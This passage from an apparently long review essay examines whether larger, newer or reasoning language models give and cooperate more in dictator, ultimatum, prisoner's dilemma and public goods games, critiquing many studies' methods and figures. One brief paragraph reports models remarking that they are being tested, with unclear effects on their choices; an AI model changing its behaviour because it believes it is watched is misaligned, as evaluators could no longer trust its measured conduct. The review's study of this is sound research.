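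A dictator who maximises the total payoff will give up $1 so that the other player gets $5, which is prosocial. But she will also keep everything if each dollar she gives up would get the other player slightly less than a dollar. People seem to combine concern for the total with other motives, and many take the option that pays them more.

Horton and colleagues made the models' choices more human-like by giving them different instructions. They told some simulated players to care only about fairness, some only about the total payoff and some only about their own payoff, and the models followed these instructions almost perfectly. They then looked for the mixture of players that best reproduced human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. Just over half the players were selfish in the mixtures for the other three models too. In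 a set of more complicated games, the mixtures predicted human choices with about half the average squared error of the models without instructions. Three of the four models therefore became more human-like when just over half of their simulated players were told to be selfish.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares two large, stronger models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) with two small, weaker open ones (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion). Each model made 100 valid choices in each role. The table shows how the models' average choices compared with those of human subjects; a dash means the team reports no significant difference.

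| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable offer | Public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | – | Lower | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | – | – | Higher |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | – | – | Lower | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |

The larger models were not consistently more generous here. The smallest model gave more than people did in both division games but contributed less than they did to the common pot. Even if the two large models had been the most generous in every game, their developers' training methods could have explained the result, because each of the four models comes from a different company.

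This study's case for a trend is about human-likeness. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from the human subjects, and checked which was more common among people. A model passed if its answer was at least as common as the human one in more than half of the draws. GPT-4o passed in every role, including in a separate game about taking risks. DeepSeek and Qwen each failed once, and Llama failed twice. The team concludes that more advanced models can behave in a human-like way while less capable models fall short.

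The test is lenient, though, because a model that always gave the most common human answer would win or tie every draw, even if its answers as a whole looked little like those of a group of people. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator games. On the team's measure of how much answers vary, people score 0.231, GPT-4o 0.054 and DeepSeek 0.030. Llama, which failed the test most often, comes closest to people, at 0.218.

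GPT-4o even passed as a responder, where it would accept $1 out of $100 every time, the whole-dollar answer closest to the selfish prediction. A model can therefore look human on this test, and look generous as a dictator, while accepting as little as a selfish responder would.

Consistency does seem to improve with capability in these experiments. In another task, each model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, while the value of a point to each of them kept changing. Wang and colleagues scored how consistent the 25 choices were with fixed preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. All four models scored at least 0.968, slightly above the range of averages in comparable human experiments. When the team put all 25 decisions into one prompt, Llama fell to 0.756 and Qwen to 0.889, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek still scored about 1. This is mild evidence that the models' play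 expresses stable preferences, but not that more capable models are more prosocial, since a player who kept every point in every round would also get a perfect score.

The answer format affected the choices of all four models. When the team replaced an open question with a list of 21 amounts, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role. The models Chan and colleagues tested also chose from lists, with only two or three options, so they might have divided money differently if they could have named any amount.

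### Larger and smaller members of the same series

Comparing different sizes of the same model removes some of these difficulties, because the models share a developer and usually much of their training. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short, informal post on an online forum, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It reports about 10,000 repeated games in which more than 100 models played one another. Smaller models tended to defect more, and within a series the larger models "consistently" lost that tendency.

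This is the most direct support for a size trend since GPT-3, and it covers far more models than the academic studies. But the post gives no defection rates, so readers can't tell whether larger models defected slightly less or almost never. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair played only about two games, though each model played about 200 in total. The post also doesn't include the number of models that belonged to a series with several sizes.

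The games were also repeated, which can give even selfish players good reasons to cooperate. With the payoffs given earlier, two players who keep cooperating get 3 points each per round, while two who keep defecting get 1. If the other player retaliates, a player who defects once gains 2 extra points now but may lose more than that later. A larger model might predict this better than a smaller one. It would then defect less because it was better at earning points, without giving any more weight to its opponent's score.

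It is also unclear whether the models were trying to earn points, because the author ranks them partly by how often they win. In a two-player match, a player who always defects can never finish behind, since the only way to fall behind is to cooperate while the other defects. A model trying to win would therefore have a strong reason to defect, even where cooperation would give both players more points.

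The author reports a correlation below 0.5 between defecting and winning, so the models that defected most did not always win most. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 finished in the top 15 while cooperating a great deal, often by persuading its opponent to agree to a draw. If larger models are generally more persuasive, they may have had less need to defect. That would be another way for capability to raise cooperation without making a model kinder.

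### Human-like choices about risk and time

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that models' answers to preference questions become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. This is the broadest result on size and preferences, but the study is not about generosity. They tested twelve models, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In each family they compared a large model with a smaller one of the same generation and with an older one. Each model answered 16 questions from psychology experiments 100 times each.

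Six of the questions were about preferences. Claude 2, the older Anthropic model, gave mostly human-like answers to one of them, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Google's large Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five.

Bini and colleagues describe these preferences as being about risk and time. One of their questions, from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts. In the first, a person has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, she has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the certain amount in the first part and the coin toss in the second,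 because they treat losses differently from gains.

In this study, an answer counts as human-like only if it departs from expected utility theory, the usual economic account of rational choice under risk, in the way most people do. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly rational answers to three of the six questions and the larger Opus to none, so the larger model had more of the human biases. But a choice between a certain $500 and a coin toss affects only the chooser's own money, so a selfish person and a generous one could give the same answer. A model could therefore become more like people in this respect without becoming less selfish.

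The team found the opposite pattern in the other ten questions, about beliefs such as estimates of probability. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers and made fewer of the usual human mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while a smaller model of the same generation got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

Aher and colleagues had found something similar in the GPT-3 family. They had models simulate people estimating quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, and with text-davinci-003 most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to every question. So greater capability tends to make models less human-like on questions that have a correct answer.

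Bini and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback partly explains the trend in preferences, since it rewards answers that people like, but they did not test this. Their size comparisons are also partly guesswork, because some developers keep parameter counts secret. For OpenAI, the team treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4.

### Newer models and the ultimatum game

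Gu makes the most explicit claim that models' behaviour in a game of division has changed over time. He had ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro play Araujo and Uhlig's version of the ultimatum game and collected 6,832 offers. Each model's average offer was between 30% and 47%, whereas the averages for Araujo and Uhlig's six models ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%. Gu suggests that alignment training, by which he chiefly means successive rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, has moved the models' behaviour towards human norms.

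Even if he is right, the models have not become more generous. The simple average of the six earlier figures is just under 40%, well inside Gu's range. The offers now vary less because both the very low offers and the offers of two thirds have disappeared.

The two sets of models also differ in size, developer and type, as well as age. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six are open models that researchers can run themselves, while Gu's five are consumer products. Developers commonly add their own instructions and other features to such products, and these may affect an offer as much as the underlying model does.

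GPT-5 mini made the lowest offers of all the models, although it is a fairly recent OpenAI model with extensive post-training. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier models lacked the right training. A better test would follow one model family through several releases, using the same prompts and access method.

Gu's explanation also seems to conflict with Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that training had made some models too polite, because in Gu's account much the same kind of training made the extreme offers disappear. Both could be true of different training methods, but testing this would require comparing versions of a model that differ only in their training.

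Gu goes further and proposes that repeated training on human feedback causes models to behave as if they were human. He finds that all five models offer more when the responder is human, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and demand more when they act on behalf of a human, by 11 to 26 points. The pattern persists when the model isn't serving a human, so he argues that loyalty to a user can't fully explain it. But here, too, the higher offers to people may be merely strategic, and his finding that all five models earn 25% to 63% less than they could doesn't settle whether they are.

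Dictator gifts are better evidence about selfishness, and Polachek and colleagues tested several generations of models from two developers. Among OpenAI's models, the average gift more than tripled between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but about half of that rise had disappeared by the model the researchers call GPT-5.1. Newer OpenAI models were therefore not consistently more generous, although the newer of Google's two Gemini models gave more than the older one.

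### The size trend that remains

The best remaining evidence for the first premise comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same post-trained family. Larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models preferred equal splits more strongly than smaller ones in a dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't be the reason. In the informal tournament, larger models in a series defected less, though perhaps for strategic reasons.

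Some more recent models are exceptions. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away far more than the model that appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released within about two months of Sonnet in 2025 and sells as the more capable of the two. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, the larger Llama offered less than the smaller one. Larger models are therefore less selfish in some post-trained families and some games. Even in those cases, it is doubtful that size alone is responsible, because the results for GPT-3 without instruction tuning stayed flat as size increased.

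## Evidence that models give less when they reason more

The amount of reasoning is another stand-in for capability, besides model size and release date. When researchers vary it, the trend often reverses, and models that write out more intermediate steps before choosing tend to give and cooperate less.

Some researchers have the same model play with and without reasoning. Many others compare a reasoning model with a different model from the same developer, which is less informative because the two models may differ in many other ways.

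### Adding reasoning to the same model

*Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided 100 coins in the ultimatum game. When the prompt only asked for an offer, GPT-4 nearly always offered 50. When the prompt also included ten decisions by human players, some offers fell to 40. The team then added a reason to each human decision and asked the model to give a reason for its own. Offers of 40 became the most common, followed by 45, except at the setting that makes answers least random. The team concludes that better reasoning moves play towards what theory predicts for selfish players and away from what people do.

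This is weak evidence. An offer of 40 is far from zero and close to the human average. The team also wrote the reasoning in the examples, so the model may have imitated it instead of reasoning better. As a responder without examples, GPT-4 refused many offers of close to half. With examples, it nearly always accepted offers above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less, whereas a selfish responder would accept any positive amount. The examples made its responses more sensible, but not clearly more selfish.

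*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports a much larger drop. In its experiments, GPT-4o played the four-player public goods game described earlier once and chose whether to contribute all of its 100 points or none.

Li and Shirado ran 100 trials in each condition. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps before answering, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it cooperated in 33% of trials. In another condition, they asked the model to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40% of trials.

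Randomness alone doesn't explain the drop in cooperation from 96%. More random answers would lower the rate, but only to about 50%, and both conditions ended below that. The step-by-step condition is better evidence than the request to reconsider, which may prompt a model to change its answer by implying that the first one was wrong.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a similar drop in open models. Each model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as earlier (3, 1, 5 and 0). Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they gave only their choice. When they reasoned step by step, Llama 3 70B almost always defected, and the two Qwen models cooperated in roughly 15% and 22% of rounds. A smaller Llama model defected almost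 every time, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

Cooperation dropped less with a different reasoning prompt. When asked to reason privately before committing to a choice, the three larger models still cooperated in roughly 40% to 70% of rounds, with large differences between runs.

The prompt also stated that mutual defection was the game's Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only her own choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that removing this statement made almost no difference, but they tested this only in the condition without reasoning. A model that reasons step by step may still have used the statement as a hint.

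In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also compared otherwise similar prompts with and without written reasoning. They had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue. When Llama 3.3 70B could see the last 80 rounds of the trust game, it cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model used its reasoning to list past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify.

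But that was the game in which reasoning reduced Llama's cooperation most. In the other three, Llama reasoned and still cooperated in every round. In ten of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or more with written reasoning, even as the visible history grew. So reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation in the same model, but it doesn't always.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

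Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. In each row below, the figure for the model without reasoning comes first.

| Pair | Dictator gift | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
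| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

In all four pairs, the reasoning model gave less in the dictator game than its non-reasoning counterpart, which also brought the average gift closer to the human average of about 28%. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1 and Gemini Flash Thinking cooperated much less than people, who cooperate about 37% of the time, while their non-reasoning counterparts cooperated much more.

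Of the four comparisons, only Claude's used the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Claude cooperated more than 90% of the time in both dilemmas either way. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each of the other pairs share most of their training data and methods because they were released close together. But OpenAI released o1 about seven months after GPT-4o and could have changed much else in that time. Some of the largest drops in the table may therefore have causes other than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also defected nearly every time in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it isn't a reasoning model.

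Li and Shirado then tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In one game, the model had shared points with a partner who kept everything, and it could give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In another, it could give up 6 points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o punished in 13% of trials in the first game and 98% in the second, compared with 4% and 59% for o1. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in both games.

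The results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gave less than DeepSeek-V3 as a dictator, but as a responder in the ultimatum game it demanded at least 22% of the money on average, while V3 demanded only 10%. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so R1 was further from the selfish prediction in that role. Whether that made it more prosocial depends on whether one sees refusing low offers as fairness or spite.

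Li and Shirado tested how reasoning models affect a group by having groups of four, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mix 100 times and didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. These totals seem to count only a group's gains beyond its endowments, and those gains could be at most 4,000 points.

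In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But GPT-4o became less cooperative over the rounds, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. With two players of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. o1 cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o, so it was not simply following a rule to always defect.

### A public goods game with sanctions

Human groups often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders or rewarding contributors, which a one-shot public goods game doesn't allow. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models this option in a game adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a player chose between an institution that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied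 the contributions within each institution by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

Members of the sanctioning institution then had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. For one token, a player could add one token to another member's payoff or take away three. If everyone joined this institution, contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each would earn 52 tokens per round. If they all contributed nothing, each would earn 40.

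Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns. The table also shows how often players contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which the team counts as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
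| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

Every model without special training in reasoning contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Llama contributed about as much on average as the people in the original experiment, who gave 18.3 tokens. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's players gradually abandoned the sanctioning institution and stopped contributing, while those of o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept contributing about 10 tokens regardless of what happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning alternated between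 cooperation and defection.

To enforce contributions, all nine model set-ups, including the cooperative ones, used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

These comparisons are all between different models, except for the one between the three reasoning settings of o3-mini. Its average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Payoffs fell, perhaps because players used more punishment relative to rewards at the higher settings. The team ran the high setting only once because of the cost, as with o1-preview, so the differences may be partly due to chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that a model contributes less with each increase in reasoning.

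The prompts also asked every model to justify its decisions. GPT-4o still kept contributing, although writing out reasons had made it much less cooperative in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. The repeated rounds and the possibility of sanctions here may explain the difference.

### Newer models

Most of the reasoning models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025. The most recent comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), shows no general drop in cooperation among newer reasoning models. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. Among older models without reasoning, the rates ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

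These averages depend heavily on the mix of partners. Half the partners played generously, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, while the other half cooperated just enough to exploit the model. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

De Melo and colleagues also tried a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they were trying to match a partner's defection. Since the older models didn't reliably follow the payoffs in this game, some of their cooperation in other games may also reflect a poor grasp of the incentives.

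The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, whereas the older ones didn't have to in the main runs. De Melo and colleagues recommend testing one model with reasoning switched on and off.

Affonso made a similar comparison in repeated games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "thinking" version 26.5%, a much smaller gap than Li and Shirado found for Gemini 2.0. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3, the opposite of their result. Reasoning therefore doesn't consistently reduce cooperation in repeated games, where a partner can retaliate. In one-shot dilemmas, reasoning may no longer make much difference because recent models defect with or without it, according to CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark.

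### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out which option pays it most. In the public goods game, for example, a contributor gets back only half of what she puts in. A model should be more likely to notice this if it compares the outcomes step by step than if it answers immediately.

But this calculation also shows that everyone does better if all four players contribute, so a model that cared about the group's total would contribute after working it out. Reasoning leads a model to keep its points only if it also takes its own payoff as the goal, which the prompt never told it to do. In one example that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o supplied this goal itself, and the last of its five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

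The written justifications in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Players in groups where cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than players in cooperative groups to appeal to a Nash equilibrium, and 28 points more likely to mention free-riding. But only o1-mini showed this collapse, so these differences may be due more to that model than to reasoning in general.

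Gifts in the dictator game also fell with reasoning in all four of Li and Shirado's pairs. This suggests that reasoning does more than help models find the selfish option, since a dictator obviously earns most by keeping everything. For o1, the fall was 8 percentage points, compared with more than 75 in each of the two dilemmas. Working out the dominant strategy could therefore explain much of the drop in the dilemmas, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because a dictator can give a little less, while a player in these dilemmas has to give everything or nothing.

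Some evidence suggests that models also behave in selfish-looking ways when they gain nothing directly from it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and it used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its written thoughts. Both o3 and GPT-5 mini wrote about the task in terms of trade, although it involved no market. A dominant-strategy calculation doesn't explain this well, because the agents lost nothing by helping. The models may have learned to treat such situations as competitive.

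Training is a second possible explanation. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. A model trained this way may respond to a social dilemma as if it also had one correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Li and Shirado suggest a related possibility, that reasoning models may have inherited a competitive approach because some reasoning techniques go back to programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They offer this as a broad hypothesis that they did not test.

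Prompting GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two ordinary models, to reason lowered their cooperation, so the effect does not require training in reasoning. In the public goods game, GPT-4o's cooperation rate with 15 reasoning steps was 33%, close to o1's 20%, so prompting alone reproduced most of the gap between the two models. Training in reasoning is not sufficient either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with extended thinking switched on. At most, such training seems to strengthen an effect that also occurs without it.

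A third explanation is that models recognise the games from textbooks and give the answer an examiner would want. The best evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, the smallest model that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested. It cooperated only 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but 51% of the time on average when the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task, with large differences between runs. The model wasn't reasoning in either case, so this shows that recognition can lower cooperation, but not that reasoning lowers it by making recognition more likely.

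Models sometimes write that they are being tested. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports "nontrivial rates" of such remarks in cooperation tasks, especially for GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning is open to inspection. The effect on a model's choices is unclear. A model might defect if it treats the task as a game theory exam, or cooperate if it treats it as a test of character. The paper also warns that written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a choice, which is a problem for any explanation based on what models write.

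Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story, and o1-mini still mostly defected, which counts somewhat against the exam explanation. Li and Shirado's prompts don't name the games either, although they do tell the model that it is in a study. A better test would measure the effect of reasoning separately in recognisable and disguised versions of the same game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disguised the prisoner's dilemma only in the condition without reasoning.

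In that experiment, replacing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" also reduced the three larger models' cooperation from 100% to between 36% and 52%, without any reasoning. Much of their apparent generosity was a response to the word "cooperate", so reasoning may partly have replaced a habit of picking that word. That habit can't explain GPT-4o's drop in Li and Shirado's game, where the options were called A and B.

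The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter as well as the amount. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on written examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. The team selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. The games were also almost certain to continue after each round, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

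## Whether capability or training explains the differences

Much of the variation between models may come from post-training rather than capability. If so, the argument's second premise, that greater capability causes more prosocial play, is false.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso makes the broadest comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers. His 38 games include social dilemmas, auctions, bargaining games and coordination games, in which players gain by making matching choices. He averages each model's cooperation rate over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. The averages range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

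The models were much more alike in games that test skill. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for strategic depth (roughly how many steps ahead a player reasons) ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Models with similar skill at games can therefore cooperate at very different rates.

Cooperation also changed a great deal between releases. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The even smaller GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate of all. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The newer models in both series are generally more capable, so capability can't have had a consistent effect that outweighed all other factors.

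Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation across OpenAI's models, but this compares a Mini model with a Nano model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell about eightfold. He also writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini, which can't be right, because defection only rose from about 50% to 94%.

Larger models also changed between releases, even within the same numbered generation. OpenAI's cooperation rate rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

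Affonso nevertheless sees some sign that larger models cooperate more within a generation. GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini. The four larger Claude models also cooperated far more (69% to 72%) than the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39% to 40%). He suggests that larger models are better able to represent cooperative norms from their training text. If he is right, greater capability would make models more cooperative, although changes in training could hide this effect.

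His cooperation rate is an imperfect measure of prosocial behaviour. In the "harsh" version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator 0, so the players' combined score is highest when only one defects. In another of the ten games, players choose whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable when fewer than 60% of them go, and it is unclear which choice is the generous one.

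### Different opponents

The gap between large and small models may also come from differences in how they were tested. Affonso's 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies. His nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, which included tit for tat, always cooperating, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. Each frontier model played each combination only once, so Opus 4.6's rate comes from 72 games, compared with 528 for Haiku.

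A player who reciprocates will cooperate more when its partners do. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If its partners cooperate 40% of the time, its own cooperation rate is

0.40 × 92.8% + 0.60 × 4.5% ≈ 40%

If they cooperate 75% of the time, it is

0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 4.5% ≈ 71%

These are almost exactly the rates for Haiku and for the larger Claude models. Different partners alone could therefore produce the whole gap between two models with identical policies.

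In the actual games, Haiku followed a different policy, cooperating only 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated. The partners also differed less than in the example. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. By the same calculation, if both models had faced partners who cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated 49% of the time and Haiku 37%, leaving about 12 points of the original 32-point gap.

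The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other models. The first four columns of figures and labels come from Affonso.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Rate if partners cooperated half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
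| GPT-4o Mini | Models and strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Models and strategies | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and strategies | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and strategies | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 9% |
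| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and strategies | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |

Some of the apparent effect of size disappears when the models have equally cooperative partners. GPT-4.1 cooperated 15 percentage points more than GPT-4.1 Mini in the published figures, but only about 3 points more with such partners. Much more of the change between generations remains. The cooperation rate still falls from 43% to 7% across OpenAI's Mini models and rises from 9% to 42% across Google's Flash models. GPT-5 Nano would have a low rate with any partners, because it hardly ever cooperated even after its partner had.

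The adjusted rates are rough because they leave out the first round and pool games with different payoffs. They also treat the partners' behaviour as fixed, although it partly depends on the model, since tit for tat cooperates with those who cooperate. The models may have caused some of the difference between Opus 4.6's partners and Haiku's, and the adjustment wrongly removes that part too. Running both models against the same list of opponents would settle the matter.

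The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes two experiments of 54,560 and about 3,300 trials, nearly 58,000 in all, but reports a total of 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, but those for the nine frontier models come to 3,937. The summary table gives Anthropic's average cooperation rate as 55.2%, but the published rates for its six models average 60.2%. These discrepancies wouldn't obviously change the main pattern, but they make it hard to know which trials are missing and whether they differ from the rest.

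### How much the developer explains

Affonso's main conclusion is that a model's developer explains more of the variance in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. The table he cites for this lists averages and ranges for each developer but doesn't compare the developer's influence with that of the other factors.

Affonso's published rates allow part of the comparison. Across the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation, and whether a model belonged to the frontier group or the cheaper group accounts for about 38%. But the two groups also had different opponents. With the adjustment for equally cooperative partners, the developer still accounts for about 36% and the group for only about 22%, which favours his conclusion.

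Nearly two thirds of the variance in cooperation is between models from the same developer. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so one could predict very little about a model's cooperation from knowing only that it came from one of these companies.

Anthropic's models are the most alike, at least within each price tier, and they also explain their choices in similar language. Affonso found that models from the same developer worded their explanations more similarly than models from different developers, but this difference disappeared when he left Anthropic out. He suggests that constitutional AI makes Anthropic's models behave more consistently, but acknowledges that his data can't establish the cause. Anthropic's models differ from others in their training text and design as well as in their post-training.

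Other studies also find large differences between model families. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round, while Phi cooperated in only 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners. But models within a family can also differ widely. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Both models come from Alibaba and are about the same size, so the gap must come from something else that changed between the two releases.

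### What post-training does to play

Some developers of open models publish the base model and later versions from its training, so researchers can compare them directly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coopshift* for seven model families, using one model size from each, between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model after further training on human preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds, with the same rules and prompts at every training stage.

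The table shows how often the models made the cooperative choice when they could see the last 40 rounds. Each figure is an average over the seven families and four levels of the game's main payoff.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the common pot | 58% | 38% | 37% |
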